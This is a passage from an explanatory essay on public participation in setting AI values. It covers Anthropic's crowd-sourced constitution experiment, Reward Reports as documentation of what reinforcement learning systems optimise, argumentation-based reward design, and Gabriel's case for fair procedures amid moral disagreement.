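Anthropic and a nonprofit called the Collective Intelligence Project tried such a vote on a small scale in 2023. They invited about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The organisers turned the proposals with broad support into a written constitution, similar in form to the one Anthropic had drafted for its own model. The two documents overlapped by roughly half. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

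Anthropic trained one model on each document. The two models did about equally well at language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's rules showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. In 2024 Anthropic said it had added a principle about respecting disability rights to Claude's constitution, and credited this research.

So public input can change what a company asks of its models, in this case by adding something its own staff had left out. A thousand people voted on the proposals, but Anthropic and its partner decided to ask only Americans, chose how to sort and word the proposals, and kept control over which of them reached the product.

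### What a Reward Report would record

People can't object to a reward function they know nothing about. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, propose that designers publish a document explaining what a system optimises and why. A designer would record

- what kinds of feedback the system learns from
- which measures of performance the designer considered
- why the chosen situations, actions and rewards seemed appropriate
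- what would require the designer to revise the report.

Revising a Reward Report matters because a system can change the place where it works. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) compares these reports with "model cards", which describe a machine-learning model at one moment. It gives the example of navigation apps that jammed suburban roads in Los Gatos, California, by sending too many drivers along a short cut. A description of the app written before launch could have been accurate without mentioning this effect. In a Reward Report, the designers would state what they expected and what evidence would prove them wrong, then update the report as the effects appeared.

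Hugging Face's *Brief introduction to RL documentation*, a course page by Lambert, describes the central part of such documentation as a log of changes the designer makes, such as new training data, and problems users notice, such as harmful behaviour. For the hospital program, an entry might record that the weight on survival rose from 10 to 20 in March, who asked for the change, and that a rise in patients' reported pain would trigger a review. A patient's family could dispute an entry like that much more easily than the number alone.

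Gilbert and colleagues want regulators, standards bodies and civil society groups to use the reports, and people to be able to challenge a designer's choices in court. For health care, Zhao proposes a similar document, an "evidence card" that lists every reward term, its scale and timing, and the people who helped choose it.

There is little sign that companies have taken up Reward Reports. Gilbert and colleagues wrote examples themselves, for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, the film recommender MovieLens and a traffic-control project called Flow. They also planned a conference workshop where researchers could try out and criticise the format. The Reward Reports website invites interns to help build more reports and says that many questions about the idea remain open, but it names no company that has written a report for its own product.

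Lambert explains that some of the most influential systems are in private companies with little regulation, so the work of documenting them "falls on the public". Outsiders can describe how a chatbot behaves, but they usually can't find out which alternatives its designers rejected or why they gave one signal more weight than another. Reward Reports are meant to record this information, so they probably won't achieve much until a law or a large customer requires them.

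Most patients and drivers would struggle to read even a complete report if it consisted of formulas. Chaput (2023), in *Using argumentation to design reward functions*, wants users, lawyers, regulators and moral philosophers to help choose a system's values, and sees the mathematics as a barrier. He proposes building the reward from a diagram of arguments that can conflict. In the taxi app, "this driver has earned little today" could support giving a driver the next job, and "he has just turned down five jobs" could count against it. People could then dispute an argument without reading any code. Chaput also wants designers to update rewards as a society's ethical views change, though he doubts that such arguments can express every value.

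### The objection that fairness is also a contested value

A critic of Gabriel can say that a fair procedure doesn't avoid moral disagreement, because people also disagree about what makes a procedure fair. His approach assumes that people are free and equal. Someone who thinks that senior doctors should decide about intensive care, because they understand it best, won't accept giving everyone in the city one vote. The drivers' vote gave a tie under one method and Z under another, and if they vote on which method to use, they need a method for that vote too. Gabriel admits that choosing a procedure could lead to such a regress.

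His reply draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who thought that a perfect system for combining people's views probably does not exist and that designing rules for this purpose is an art. People can still compare imperfect procedures, discuss their faults and improve them. The drivers may never agree on the ideal voting method, but they could easily agree that a recorded vote is better than having the company set the rule in secret.

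People often accept a procedure even when they dislike its result. The third driver loses 8 a day if Z wins and Y doesn't. He may live with that if he had the chance to argue for Y and the drivers will vote again next year. He has much less reason to accept the same rule if it was chosen by an engineer he has never met.

The reply shows that some procedures are better than others, and that people can make progress without agreeing on everything. But the choice of procedure still depends on values. Gabriel would probably accept this, since he relies on equality and freedom, which are themselves values. His approach still requires philosophy, but to work out what people owe one another when they disagree about what is good, rather than to settle what is good.

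A fair procedure can also produce a bad answer. Gabriel notes that people in the past accepted serious injustices as normal, and that we may be making similar mistakes today. He therefore wants a process that can cope with widespread moral error, and warns against tying AI too closely to present opinion. A city might hold a fair vote on its hospital's reward function and still give too little weight to people who can't speak for themselves. The unconscious patient in intensive care can't vote on the day, and her doctors, her family and the people who voted last year could each claim to speak for her.
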